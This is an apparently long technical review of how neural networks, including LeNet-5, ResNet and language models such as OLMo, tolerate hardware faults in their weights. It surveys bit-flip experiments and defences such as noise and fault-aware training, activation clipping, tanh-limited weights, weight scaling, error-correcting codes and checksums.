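Piuri's *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks* (2001) sets out to refute the claim that neural networks are, in general, inherently fault tolerant. It also points out a weakness in the brain analogy. Engineers normally limit damage by confining an error to one module, but in a network that distributes its information, an error in one weight affects the whole computation, though it usually doesn't completely destroy any part of it.

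Some errors disappear on the way to the output because of the neuron's nonlinear function. Piuri used an S-shaped function, the sigmoid, which levels off at −1 and +1:

$$f(s) = \frac{1 - e^{-s}}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

If a fault adds $\epsilon$ to the sum $s$, the output changes by $f(s+\epsilon) - f(s)$. With $\epsilon = 1$, the output rises by 0.46 at $s = 0$ but by only 0.003 at $s = 6$, where the curve is almost flat. A network whose neurons mostly operate on the flat parts will therefore mask many small errors. A large enough error can still push a neuron from one end of the curve to the other. Piuri objected that much earlier work had assumed small errors, which digital hardware does not guarantee.

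For the simulations, Piuri trained networks of different sizes to sort random patterns into six classes. The smallest had just enough neurons for the task, and the largest had about twice as many. Piuri then corrupted single weights, several weights, or a neuron's entire output. The results were practically identical whether Piuri added an error to the correct value or replaced it with a fixed value.

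One or a few simultaneous weight faults had a very small but nonzero effect. Faulty neurons caused far larger errors, which Piuri called surprisingly high given the general belief that neural networks tolerate faults. The effect was worst in the output layer, where no other neuron can take over.

Retraining masked the weight faults almost completely. More error remained after a neuron fault, especially if the original training had stopped early. Piuri concluded that networks are not inherently fault tolerant and that designers cannot rely on learning alone.

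Piuri's conclusion is right if tolerance means masking every fault, but the evidence for it comes mostly from faulty neurons. The results for faulty weights are fairly favourable to the view Piuri argued against. They are also hard to compare with those for the aircraft controller, where losing a weight could be disastrous. A classifier gives the same answer as long as the correct class still scores highest, while a controller's errors feed back into its next inputs and can grow. The task probably explains part of the difference in results.

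Piuri also noted that one physical fault can cause several faults in the abstract network. If a digital chip uses the same circuit for many connections, damage to that circuit corrupts all of them. A network's tolerance of single weight faults is therefore weak evidence that it would tolerate a physical fault on such a chip.

### The bits and layers that do the damage

Deep networks have so many weights that losing one typically has no visible effect. But a fault in digital memory can make a weight enormously larger. In *The Impact of Faults on DNNs*, a case study from KTH in Stockholm, Malekzadeh, Rohbani and colleagues measured the effects on LeNet-5, a network with about 132,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits with 99% accuracy.

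The network's weights are 32-bit floating-point numbers, all between about −0.6 and 0.6 and most between −0.1 and 0.1. Malekzadeh and colleagues took one weight and flipped each of its 32 bits separately. Flipping the top exponent bit reduced the network's accuracy from 99% to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits. Flipping the sign bit or any fraction bit left accuracy almost unchanged. Flipping the next exponent bit effectively sets the weight to zero, which the network tolerates easily.

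A number format with fewer bits doesn't necessarily help. According to Malekzadeh and colleagues, neither the 16-bit nor the 64-bit floating-point format reduces the error rate. In the standard 16-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. This is far smaller than the roughly 10³⁸ that the same flip produces in the 32-bit format, but still about 50,000 times the largest fault-free weight in LeNet-5. A random flip in a 16-bit weight is also twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit as one in a 32-bit weight, because there are half as many bits.

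Traiola and colleagues compared number formats on ResNet-18 and found that integer formats limit the damage from weight faults. Much of a network's apparent natural tolerance therefore comes from its number format.

Malekzadeh and colleagues also compared layers by flipping one, ten or twenty random bits in each. The convolutional layers, which come first and look for local patterns in the image, were more sensitive than the fully connected layers that follow. They attribute this to a huge value near the input spreading through the rest of the network, but they cite an earlier study of LeNet that found the opposite. That study's explanation is also plausible: the pooling layer after each convolutional layer condenses the results and may remove some abnormal values before they reach the output.

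The evidence for the ranking is weaker than you would expect from the number of trials. With one random flip per trial, only about three of 100 trials hit a top exponent bit, so the comparison between layers depends on a few events. Malekzadeh and colleagues extended some runs to 2,000 trials, which gives about 60 such events in a layer. This is better, but it would still be unwise to protect only the convolutional layers of a different network based on this result.

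Fault tolerance also depends on the type of neuron. When Malekzadeh and colleagues replaced ReLU with a sigmoid, which cannot output more than 1, far fewer of the injected faults reduced accuracy. The change lowered the fault-free network's accuracy by one percentage point. A ReLU neuron passes on a huge positive sum unchanged, so the masking that Piuri described for large sums is mostly absent from networks that use ReLU.

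### Losing 40% of the weights

Deep networks can clearly do without many of their weights. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, showed that accuracy depends heavily on which weights are removed and whether the network is retrained. They trained a network with three convolutional layers on handwritten digits, removed the smallest 80% of its weights, and retrained it. Accuracy was 98.3%, the same as without this pruning. When they instead set a random 80% of the unpruned network's weights to zero, without retraining, accuracy fell to 12%.

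These networks had also undergone adversarial training, in which they were trained on images altered slightly to mislead them. Dangarikar and Merkel tested whether either this training or pruning makes a network more vulnerable to faults. They set 10% of the remaining weights to zero at a time, up to 80%, and repeated each experiment with five random starting points.

The adversarially trained networks lost accuracy at lower fault rates than normally trained ones, and the gap became noticeable beyond 20%. Dangarikar and Merkel hypothesize that adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes to a position that works well against altered images but is fragile when weights change. The adversarially trained networks also received five extra rounds of training, so the two groups differed in more than the type of images.

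Pruning had no clear effect. With 40% of the remaining weights lost, the adversarially trained networks had these accuracies on unaltered images:

| Weights pruned beforehand | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.4% | 31.1 points |
| 20% | 80.9% | 13.8 points |
| 40% | 93.6% | 1.4 points |
| 60% | 89.1% | 7.0 points |
| 80% | 72.4% | 17.0 points |

Moderate pruning appears to help, but Dangarikar and Merkel rightly don't conclude that it does from five runs with such a large spread. An average of 70% with a standard deviation of 31 points could come from four networks at about 84% and one at about 15%, with none near the average. The damage depends on which weights fail as well as on the fault rate.

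Hardware is unlikely to lose 40% of a network's weights at random, so these experiments are more useful for understanding networks than chips. They also tested only weights stuck at zero, which is the mild fault in both the aircraft controller and floating-point memory. A network that survives losing 30% of its weights may still fail because of a fault in the top exponent bit of one weight.

### Single critical weights in language models

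Some large language models cannot work without a few particular weights, even though they have billions. Yu and colleagues described these weights in 2025 and called them super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment by setting the weights at the published positions to zero in five models.

All five models collapsed, which Subramanian and colleagues measured with perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token of a real text. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B, which has seven billion weights, and by a factor of 3,663 in the smaller OLMo-1B. A model can have several super weights, so these figures may reflect the loss of more than one, but still only a tiny fraction of the model's weights.

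The apparent damage depended strongly on the test. On four-option science questions, OLMo-1B's accuracy fell from 61% to 27%, close to guessing. OLMo-7B's fell only from 73% to 60.5%, although its perplexity had risen more than OLMo-1B's. Subramanian and colleagues explain that the model only has to rank four given answers, which it can often still do when it can no longer write sensible text. Testing OLMo-7B only on these questions would therefore make the damage look moderate.

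Critical weights in language models also seem to matter for nearly every input. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 random text samples through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in the network's internal values. Nine weight positions appeared in every sample. So unlike the network with the faulty ReLU neuron, which showed errors only on some inputs, a model that loses these weights will probably work normally on few inputs.

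In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the weights of largest magnitude, with no measurable effect. They infer that not all models have super weights. But they had no published super-weight positions for these five, so the result mainly shows that magnitude is a poor way to find critical weights, as it was in the aircraft controller in 1992. The models may still have super weights that are not among their largest weights.

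Super weights are a minor danger when random bits flip in floating-point models. OLMo-1B has 1.28 billion weights, so only about one random flip in 140 million would hit any of the nine super-weight positions. In a 16-bit format, one flip in 16 hits a weight's top exponent bit, which can make an ordinary weight enormous. Super weights are much more relevant to attackers, who can choose what to corrupt.

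Quantised models store weights as small integers, which have no exponent bits, so the danger of a fault depends more on which weight it hits, and rare critical positions can dominate the results. This fits the rare collapses of the 8-bit language model OPT-125M. A single faulty bit was enough to reproduce some of them.

The location of a fault should matter in another way in mixture-of-experts models, where a small router selects a few of many blocks of weights, called experts, for each token. A fault in an expert has no effect until the router selects that expert, whereas the router processes every token. If a layer sends each token to two of eight experts and uses all eight equally, each expert handles a quarter of the tokens. A fault in a rarely selected expert could go unnoticed in a short test and cause errors only on unusual text.

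Experiments on language models also differ in which faults they allow. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes 3,200 GPU-hours of tests that flip bits in the stored weights of reasoning and code-writing models, with separate injections into the attention layers, feed-forward layers, input embeddings and output layer. One benchmark, the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

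*ReaLM* (2025), by contrast, assumes that error-correcting codes keep the stored weights intact. It injects temporary errors into the results of calculations, mainly in the higher bits. The assumption is reasonable for well-protected hardware, but tolerance of temporary errors does not establish that a model can tolerate a wrong weight, which affects every calculation that uses it.

### Why average accuracy misleads

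In most of these experiments, the typical weight fault has almost no effect, and a small minority of faults cause nearly all the damage. This is partly because a few bits in each number format affect a weight's value far more than the rest, and partly because training makes the network depend on some weights that the others can't compensate for.

Let $q$ be the share of faults that ruin a network, $A_0$ its normal accuracy and $A_c$ its accuracy after a ruinous fault. If all other faults are harmless, the average accuracy after one random fault is

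$$\bar A = (1-q)\,A_0 + q\,A_c$$

For LeNet-5, $A_0$ is 99% and $A_c$ about 10%. If every flip of a top exponent bit reduced accuracy to $A_c$, $q$ would be 1/32 and the average accuracy 96.2%. That average is only 2.8 percentage points below $A_0$ because 31 out of 32 damaged networks would work as well as before, while the other one would be guessing.

A network that loses 2.8 points after every fault would have the same average. The two networks may be equally good for some purposes, such as sorting holiday photographs. But in a fleet of 32,000 vehicles with one flipped bit each, the first network would leave about 1,000 vehicles practically blind, while the second would make all of them slightly less reliable. Adding a small safety margin to the required accuracy might be enough for the second fleet, but it would not help the 1,000 blind vehicles in the first.

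A small experiment can also miss the problem. If researchers test ten random flips separately, there is a 73% chance that none hits a top exponent bit, and they will then report an average of about 99%. If one flip does hit that bit, the average drops to about 90%. Two groups can therefore test the same network correctly and reach quite different conclusions about its tolerance.

For a safety calculation, $q$ is more useful than $\bar A$. Suppose 1,000 bit flips reach the weights of a network per 10⁹ hours of operation, and the system is allowed to fail only once in that time. With $q = 1/32$, about 31 of the flips would ruin the network. Without other protection, $q$ would have to be at most $1/1000$ to meet the target.

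## How can a network be made to tolerate weight faults?

In the last example, the share of ruinous bit flips had to fall from 1/32 to 1/1000. Designers can train the network to depend less on individual weights, limit the values that a damaged weight or neuron can take, or repair the weight before the network uses it. Training this way requires no extra memory or computation once the network is running. Limits and repairs require some, but they can handle the exponent-bit flips that make a weight enormous.

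### Training with noise on the weights

In *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, Murray and Edwards changed every weight by a random percentage during training, so the network had to learn weights that work even when all of them are slightly wrong.

Let $L(w)$ be the loss with weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$, and let the noise add a small random number $u_i$ to each weight. To second order, the loss becomes

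$$L(w+u) \approx L(w) + \sum_i u_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} u_i u_j \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}$$

Suppose each $u_i$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$, and the noise on one weight is independent of the noise on the others. The first sum then averages out to zero, and so do the products $u_i u_j$ for two different weights. Only the squares remain, with an average of $s^2$, so the expected loss is

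$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+u)] \approx L(w) + \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}$$

The second derivatives measure how sharply the loss curves as a weight moves away from its trained value. If two sets of weights both have a loss of 0.10, but their second derivatives sum to 2 and 200, then with $s = 0.1$ their expected losses are 0.11 and 1.10. Ordinary training does not favour either set, but training with noise favours the first, where the loss is flatter.

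Murray and Edwards used noise proportional to each weight, which multiplies each second derivative by $w_i^2$. They also measured loss as squared error. For an output $o$ and a target $t$, with $L = \frac{1}{2}(o-t)^2$, the second derivative is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2} = \left(\frac{\partial o}{\partial w_i}\right)^2 + (o-t)\,\frac{\partial^2 o}{\partial w_i^2}$$

The last term fades as the error shrinks, but the squared term remains and penalises the network when its output depends heavily on a few weights. The earlier example had a neuron that adds up 100 contributions to reach a sum of 1. If each contribution is 0.01, their squares add up to 0.01. If one is 0.9 and the rest share 0.1, the squares add up to 0.81, so the penalty is 81 times as large. Noise therefore pushes the network to spread contributions evenly, which ordinary training does not do.

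Murray and Edwards tested training with weight noise on two tasks, recognising letters and deciding whether a patch of a photograph showed an eye. They trained 35 networks at each of five noise levels, from none to changes of 40%, and reduced the noise towards the end of training. When they removed up to a quarter of the weights at random, the networks trained with noise held up better. Those trained at the 40% level also classified 75.4% of unseen patches correctly, compared with 67.9% for networks trained without noise. But the tests with missing weights used the training examples, so they don't show how well a damaged network handles new inputs.

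The approximation holds only for small changes, and Murray and Edwards acknowledge that it is no longer accurate at 40% noise. It fails completely for an exponent-bit flip. If a flip turns 0.1 into about 3.4 × 10³⁷ and the second derivative is 1, the formula gives an increase in loss of about 6 × 10⁷⁴, but the squared error can't exceed ½ per output if the network's outputs lie between 0 and 1. The formula can also underestimate the damage. If a ReLU neuron is off, the second derivative is zero and the formula gives no increase in loss, although an enormous weight may well switch the neuron on. Training with noise of a few percent never exposes the network to such weights, so a flat loss near the trained values doesn't show what the loss would be at 10³⁷.

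### Training with faults

Researchers can also inject the faults they want the network to tolerate, instead of noise. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks* (Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka, 1994), a report for the US Air Force, describes two early methods. Clay and Séquin set the outputs of randomly chosen hidden neurons to zero at each step of training, and Bolt did the same to randomly chosen weights. Dropout, which later became a standard way to stop networks from memorising their training examples, works much like Clay and Séquin's method.

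*FAT* (Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to quantised image classifiers with one or two bits per weight and one to four bits per neuron output. The intended chips compute a layer one channel at a time, where a channel is the set of outputs one filter produces across the image. In the worst case, a hardware fault, for example in the weight memory, can corrupt an entire channel, so Zahid and colleagues injected faults that held whole channels at one value. This is harsher than a single wrong weight, since flipping a one-bit weight only changes −1 to +1 or the reverse.

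During training, they set randomly chosen channels to one of the values at which a channel could stick. They got the best results by injecting faults into one layer at a time and switching layers with each pass through the data. The method needed no more passes than normal training. After training, they tested every channel at every possible stuck value and recorded the lowest accuracy. The smallest network had 1,920 channels to test at two values each.

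| Network | Training | Fault-free accuracy | Accuracy with the worst stuck channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit weights, 1-bit outputs, CIFAR-10 images | Normal | 84.57% | 50.83% |
| | With stuck channels | 84.75% | 82.43% |
| 2-bit weights, 2-bit outputs, CIFAR-10 images | Normal | 88.25% | 67.98% |
| | With stuck channels | 88.60% | 86.66% |
| DoReFa-Net, ImageNet images | Normal | 54.16% | 22.80% |
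| | With stuck channels | 54.19% | 49.92% |

These results are strong because they cover the worst fault of the chosen kind rather than the average one, and the networks lost no fault-free accuracy. However, the injection probability needs tuning, since at 15% instead of 10%, the one-bit network's fault-free accuracy fell slightly below that of normal training.

### Penalties on large weights

A cheaper approach is to discourage large weights. If a fault changes a weight by a given percentage, as Mehrotra and colleagues assumed in much of their work, it moves a large weight further than a small one. They added a penalty to the ordinary error $E_0$ and minimised

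$$E_1 = E_0 + \frac{c}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$$

with $c = 0.00005$ in the reported comparison. They also tried two versions in which the penalty weakens as the error falls. The networks were small ones that sorted iris flowers into three species, points on a square into its four quarters, or images of letters.

All three penalties made the networks more tolerant of changed weights than ordinary training did, but another method by Mehrotra and colleagues improved tolerance much more. They removed hidden neurons that had little effect, then repeatedly duplicated the most critical neuron and halved the outgoing weights of both copies. Simply training a larger network didn't improve the worst case, because the additional neurons did almost nothing.

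The penalty in $E_1$ probably helps so little because it shrinks large weights whether or not they are critical. Mehrotra and colleagues found that the critical connections had large weights, but that many large weights were harmless because they received only small inputs. Training with proportional noise targets the critical weights better because its penalty multiplies $w_i^2$ by the weight's influence on the output.

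Making weights smaller also does little to protect against bit flips. In an 8-bit integer format, flipping a given bit changes a weight of 0.05 by the same amount as a weight of 0.5, so the relative error is ten times as large for the smaller weight. In 32-bit floating point, shrinking a weight from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the result of the worst flip from 1.7 × 10³⁸ to 3.4 × 10³⁷, which is still far more than any network can tolerate.

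### Capping the outputs of neurons

A more direct way to handle such enormous values is to stop them from spreading. During normal operation, a layer's outputs stay within a limited range, which engineers can measure on training data. A value far outside that range probably comes from a fault.

Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations*, describe several methods that use this. The simplest replaces ReLU with a function that cannot exceed a fixed limit, such as ReLU6, which stops at 6. FT-ClipAct sets outputs above a threshold $T$ to zero. Ranger, another method from around 2020, caps them at a limit obtained from measured values. For a neuron's sum $s$, the two rules are

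$$\varphi_{\text{zero}}(s) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } 0 \le s \le T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \varphi_{\text{cap}}(s) = \min(\max(s, 0),\, T)$$

Suppose the threshold is $T = 5$ and a fault raises a healthy sum of 1 to 10³⁷. Zeroing the sum leaves an error of 1, while capping it at $T$ leaves an error of 4. If the healthy sum is 4, zeroing leaves an error of 4 and capping an error of 1. Zeroing is the better guess if most of the neuron's healthy outputs are small, which is common with ReLU. Neither method repairs the weight, so the neuron will be wrong again on the next input.

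Capping the output of each ReLU also leaves the last layer unprotected, because that layer has no ReLU. An enormous weight there can give one class an enormous score on nearly every input, or rule that class out, so the last layer needs its own limit.

Choosing a threshold is harder for language models. In models with super weights, such as OLMo-1B, large activation spikes are part of normal operation. A threshold at the 99th percentile of fault-free values, which works for many image classifiers, could clip these spikes and do the same damage as a fault. A threshold above the spikes would avoid this, but it would let through fairly large errors in all the neurons whose normal values are far below it.

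### Limiting the weights

Engineers can also limit the size of the weights, but they need to account for the limit during training. Mehrotra and colleagues wanted to run their networks on an Intel chip that could only hold weights between −2.5 and 2.5. Cutting weights outside this range back to the limit after training made performance much worse. Training within the limit worked only with more hidden neurons.

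They solved this by training the network without the limit, except on the biases, and then splitting each neuron whose outgoing weights were too large into several copies with smaller ones. The copies add up to the original, so the network computes the same function. For the iris flowers, this raised the number of hidden neurons from 10 to 40. It also raised the lowest accuracy with one weight stuck at +2.5 from 54% to 74%, because each weight now contributed a smaller share of the result.

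Fuengfusin and Tamukoh's transformation limits the weights with a smooth function $\tau$ that levels off, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which lies between −1 and 1. The memory holds a weight $v$, but the network calculates with $\tau(v)$. The network also uses $\tau$ in training, so applying the limit later loses no accuracy. If a fault changes $v$ to $\hat v$, the network uses $\tau(\hat v)$, which stays within the same limits.

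For a stored value of 0.5, the network uses tanh(0.5), or about 0.46, as the weight. Flipping the top exponent bit makes the stored value 1.7 × 10³⁸, so the weight becomes 1, a change of 0.54. Flipping the sign bit makes the weight −0.46, a change of 0.92. The top exponent bit, which was the most dangerous one without tanh, therefore does less damage than the sign bit.

Fuengfusin and Tamukoh tested ResNet18, which has about 12 million weights, at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵. On average, this flips the top exponent bit of about 120 weights in the 32-bit version.

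| Number format | Weights | Fault-free accuracy | Average accuracy with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Unlimited | 69.76% | 0.10% |
| | tanh | 70.33% | 67.26% |
| 16-bit floating point | Unlimited | 69.75% | 0.10% |
| | tanh | 70.31% | 67.48% |
| 8-bit fixed point | Unlimited | 66.87% | 48.04% |
| | tanh | 67.05% | 62.58% |

Guessing among 1,000 classes would give an accuracy of 0.10%, so the change is large. The network needed only five more passes through the training data to adapt to tanh. Each average comes from only ten random fault patterns, but the standard deviations with tanh were at most 1.4 points.

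At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁴, the network with tanh lost more than half its accuracy. About 38,000 bits flip in the 32-bit version at that rate, and tanh doesn't correct the many errors that stay within its limits. It also fails to limit a few errors in floating-point formats. For example, flipping the top exponent bit of a stored 1.5 produces the special value "not a number" (NaN) rather than a large number, and the hyperbolic tangent of NaN is also NaN. Engineers can fix this by replacing NaN values with zero.

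Fuengfusin and Tamukoh argue that limiting weights takes less computation than limiting neuron outputs, because the number of weights stays the same however many inputs the network processes. This is only true if the device applies tanh to the weights once and stores the results, but then faults in the memory that holds those results would not be limited. If the device instead reads the weights from unreliable memory for every input, it has to apply tanh each time.

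### Scaling as a hidden limit

The weight scaling that Fuengfusin and Tamukoh proposed in their other study needs no new training. Before storing the weights of layer $i$, they multiply them by a constant $c_i$, and after reading them, they divide by the same constant. They choose

$$c_i = \frac{t}{\max |W_i|}$$

so that the largest weight in the layer fills most of the available range. The limit $t$ is 1.9999 for floating-point formats and 1.97 for the 8-bit format. They suggest that flip errors may behave like additive noise, which the division makes smaller.

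Scaling is another way to limit the size of damaged weights, and each layer gets its own limit. If the top exponent bit of a floating-point weight is 0 and never flips, as Fuengfusin and Tamukoh assume, no other flip can bring the stored number to 2 or more. After dividing by $c_i$, a damaged weight is smaller than $2/c_i$, which is almost exactly the largest healthy weight in the layer. The same holds for the 8-bit format, because its range ends at 2.

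Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, so $c$ is about 4. Without scaling, flipping one exponent bit can turn a weight of 0.1 into 1.6. With scaling, the same weight is stored as 0.4, and the worst permitted flip turns it into 1.6. Dividing by $c$ then gives 0.4 instead of 0.1, which is wrong but still below the layer's largest weight.

In 8-bit ResNet50 at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁴, scaling with $t = 1.97$ gave an average accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 14.4% for the baseline with $t = 1$ and 72.3% for the fault-free network. In the 32-bit version at a rate of 10⁻³, scaling raised accuracy from 4.8% to 53.8%, but only on the assumption that faults do not affect the top exponent bit. That assumption is easy to meet in these networks because only two weights in four standard image classifiers were outside the range from −2 to 2, and a short separate list could hold such exceptions.

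Scaling works less well if a layer has one unusually large weight. If that weight is 1.5 and the others are below 0.1, $c$ is only 1.3, and a fault can still make a small weight fifteen times as large as its neighbours. The division also adds computation for each weight. When Fuengfusin and Tamukoh divided only the network's final scores instead, the fault-free accuracy of AlexNet, an older image classifier, fell from 56.6% to 54.1%.

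Limiting the range of the weights may not be enough to protect a language model. The collapses of the 8-bit OPT-125M suggest that an error in a critical weight can ruin the model even when the faulty value stays within the normal range.

### Four methods on the same networks

Most studies test one method on their own choice of networks and faults, so their results are hard to compare. *Robust Neural Networks* (Morais, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Coimbra, compared dropout, different numbers of neurons, Ranger, and Stimulated Dropout, which came from an earlier Coimbra thesis. It tested them on a small image classifier and a somewhat larger one, using four datasets of digits, clothes, traffic signs and everyday objects.

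Morais flipped each of the 64 bits in 27 processor registers five times while the networks ran. Registers hold intermediate results and memory addresses as well as weights, so the faults were not limited to weights. Morais measured the share of register bits for which at least one flip lowered accuracy without causing a crash or freeze, that is, caused silent data corruption.

According to Morais's abstract, only Ranger and Stimulated Dropout consistently improved fault tolerance. The detailed results support this only for Stimulated Dropout. Ranger reduced silent corruption by 69% for the larger network on digits, but increased it by 3% to 22% on everyday objects. On clothes and traffic signs, it helped the larger network and harmed the smaller one. The original Ranger study reported favourable results, and Morais suggests that the two studies may disagree because they used different software.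 Ranger works by capping neuron outputs, which cannot correct a wrong memory address.

Stimulated Dropout reduced silent corruption on all four datasets, by 39% to 68%. But training on digits took 31 times as long for the small network and 52 times as long for the larger one, so Morais tested the method's effect on fault tolerance only in the small network. The benefit also depends on the dropout probability. With a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.2, silent corruption on digits was 84% higher, which more than cancels the benefit. Morais also cautions that running the Stimulated Dropout networks on an older version of the software than the others may have affected the comparison.

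Both doubling and halving the number of neurons increased silent corruption. Ordinary dropout had mixed effects. The thesis is weak evidence about weight faults in particular, but it is a good reason to distrust a method tested only by its inventors on their own fault model.

### Codes, copies and checksums

An error-correcting code restores the exact weight, whereas the methods so far try to limit the consequences of a wrong one. The memory stores a few check bits with each word, and each check bit records whether a certain subset of the data bits has an odd or even number of ones. A flipped bit makes a particular combination of checks fail, which identifies its position, and the memory flips it back. Common codes add eight check bits to 64 data bits, which takes 12.5% more storage, and correct one flipped bit per word.

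Such a code is very effective when flips are rare and independent, but its protection weakens quickly as flips become more common. In a network of 25 million 32-bit weights, the number of uncorrectable words rises from two or three at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵ to about 250 at 10⁻⁴ and about 24,000 at 10⁻³, roughly a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in the error rate.

Some designs avoid the extra memory by storing the check bits in the weights. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh describe one for 8-bit weights, eight of which fill a 64-bit word. In a small weight, the bit after the sign only repeats the sign, so it can hold a check bit. Special training keeps the large weights in fixed positions, and the others supply the seven check bits the code needs. A related design uses 14 check bits per word and corrects two flips. To make room, it gives up the last two bits of large weights, where an error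 matters least. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh object that the decoding takes a lot of computation, which is their main argument for scaling. However, hardware with error-correcting memory already does this decoding.

Designers can save more memory by protecting only the bits that matter. For example, they could store the top exponent bit of every 32-bit weight three times and take a majority vote. This adds two bits per weight, or about 6%. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵, 25 million unprotected weights would have about 250 flips in that bit. With the vote, an error requires two of the three copies to be wrong, so the expected number falls to less than 0.01. If all weights lie between −2 and 2, the hardware can eliminate these errors without extra storage by ignoring the stored bit and always reading it as 0.

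Selective protection also works at the level of whole channels, and fault-aware training greatly reduces the number of channels that need it. Zahid and colleagues ranked the channels of their two-bit network by how much damage a fault in each could cause, and considered triplicating the most critical ones. Keeping the error rate below 13.84% with any single channel stuck required triplicating 278 channels in the normally trained network, but only two in the network trained with faults.

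A checksum can detect a wrong weight during the calculation itself. A layer multiplies its table of weights $W$ by its inputs $x$, and the sum of the results must equal the column sums of $W$ multiplied by the same inputs:

$$\mathbf{1}^{\top}(Wx) = (\mathbf{1}^{\top}W)\,x$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Take two neurons with weights (2, −1) and (0.5, 3) and the inputs 1 and 2. The results are 0 and 6.5. The column sums are 2.5 and 2, and 2.5 × 1 + 2 × 2 is also 6.5. If a fault changes 0.5 to −0.5, the second result drops to 5.5, and the totals differ by 1.

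A second checksum, which multiplies each row by its row number before summing, can locate the error. Here the column sums are 3 and 5, so the expected total is 13, but the faulty results give 0 + 2 × 5.5 = 11. The difference of 2 is twice the difference in the first checksum, so the error is in the second neuron. Adding 1 to that neuron's result corrects it. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, each checksum adds only about 0.02% to the number of multiplications.

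The column sums have to come from the healthy weights. If the hardware calculates them after a weight has changed in memory, both sides of the check use the same wrong weight and still match. Rounding also makes the two sides differ slightly even without a fault, so engineers have to allow a small tolerance. Errors below that tolerance go undetected. After a checksum detects a fault, the device should reload the weight from a clean copy, or the same error will recur with the next input.

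### Does tolerance carry over to other faults?

Engineers rarely know exactly which faults a network will have, so it matters whether training against one kind also helps against others. The most direct tests are in the 1994 Air Force report, in which Mehrotra and colleagues trained networks on the iris flower data in several ways and tested each with three kinds of fault. Each pair of figures gives the average accuracy over all single faults of that kind, then the accuracy under the worst one.

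| Training | Fault-free | One weight lost | One neuron stuck at 0 | One neuron stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 90% / 58% | 80% / 62% | 86% / 50% |
| Random neurons set to 0 | 96% | 95% / 92% | 94% / 92% | 72% / 64% |
| Random weights set to 0 | 92% | 91% / 72% | 87% / 70% | 82% / 58% |
| Mixed faults, version 1 | 96% | 95% / 90% | 95% / 94% | 79% / 62% |
| Mixed faults, version 2 | 94% | 92% / 76% | 91% / 78% | 86% / 74% |
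| Critical neurons duplicated | 96% | 94% / 90% | 94% / 88% | 93% / 90% |

Setting neurons to zero during training made the networks very tolerant of neurons stuck at 0 and of lost weights. This makes sense, since losing a neuron is the same as losing all its outgoing weights. But when a neuron was stuck at 1, average accuracy was only 72%, compared with 86% after ordinary training, although worst-case accuracy improved from 50% to 64%.

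A plausible explanation is that the network learned a kind of redundancy that protects against missing signals but not false ones. If any one of several neurons is enough to classify a flower as a particular species, losing one of them does no harm. But if one of them fires all the time, the network will assign flowers of other species to that species. A network that needed several of these neurons to fire together would tolerate false signals better and missing ones worse.

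The test set had only 50 flowers, so each flower changes the accuracy by two percentage points, and small differences in the table mean little. On the task with four quarters of a square, which had 600 test points, training with zeroed neurons barely changed the average accuracy under neurons stuck at 1 (75% instead of 77%). Version 2 of the mixed training raised it to 92%. Training on several kinds of fault therefore seems worthwhile when we don't know which kind will occur.

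Zahid and colleagues got a more encouraging result with larger networks. They also trained their quantised classifiers with a form of dropout that sets whole channels to zero. These networks tolerated channels stuck at any value, including the largest possible one, about as well as networks trained on all the stuck values. They found this surprising and did not explain it. One difference from the 1994 iris networks, which had about ten hidden neurons, is that each layer had at least 64 channels, so a single false signal had less influence.

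The same form of dropout helped less against a different fault, in which all channels stick at one position in the image. In the network with one-bit weights and two-bit outputs, the worst such fault reduced accuracy to 64.9% after normal training, 82.5% after dropout and 86.6% after training with that fault. Dropout provided about four fifths of the improvement gained by training with the fault, but only about a third in the network with one-bit weights and one-bit outputs.

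Murray and Edwards's experiment is also a cross-test, because they trained with noise and tested with missing weights. A missing weight is a change of −100%, only two and a half times the largest change in training, so it is unsurprising that the tolerance carried over. The result is not evidence of tolerance to exponent-bit flips, which are far outside that range.

Limits on values depend less on the kind of fault. A cap at 5 applies to a neuron's output whether a particle strike, a worn-out cell or a software error made it too large. But it lets through any error that leaves the output below 5, so the network still needs training or a repair to tolerate those errors. Codes also work regardless of what flipped the bit, provided only one bit in the word flipped. A failure that corrupts a whole row of memory flips more than one bit in many words at once, even if the average bit error rate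 across the chip is tiny.

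## What can be proved about a network whose weights are faulty?

A proof can cover all faults of a stated kind, while fault injection covers only the faults and inputs tested. The result of the proof depends greatly on whether it bounds the likely damage or the worst possible damage.

A linear neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose it has 100 inputs, all equal to 1. If each weight has an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, the variances add up to 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, so the output error has a standard deviation of 0.1. If we know only that no weight is off by more than 0.01, the output could be off by as much as 1, which happens when all the errors have size 0.01 and the same sign.

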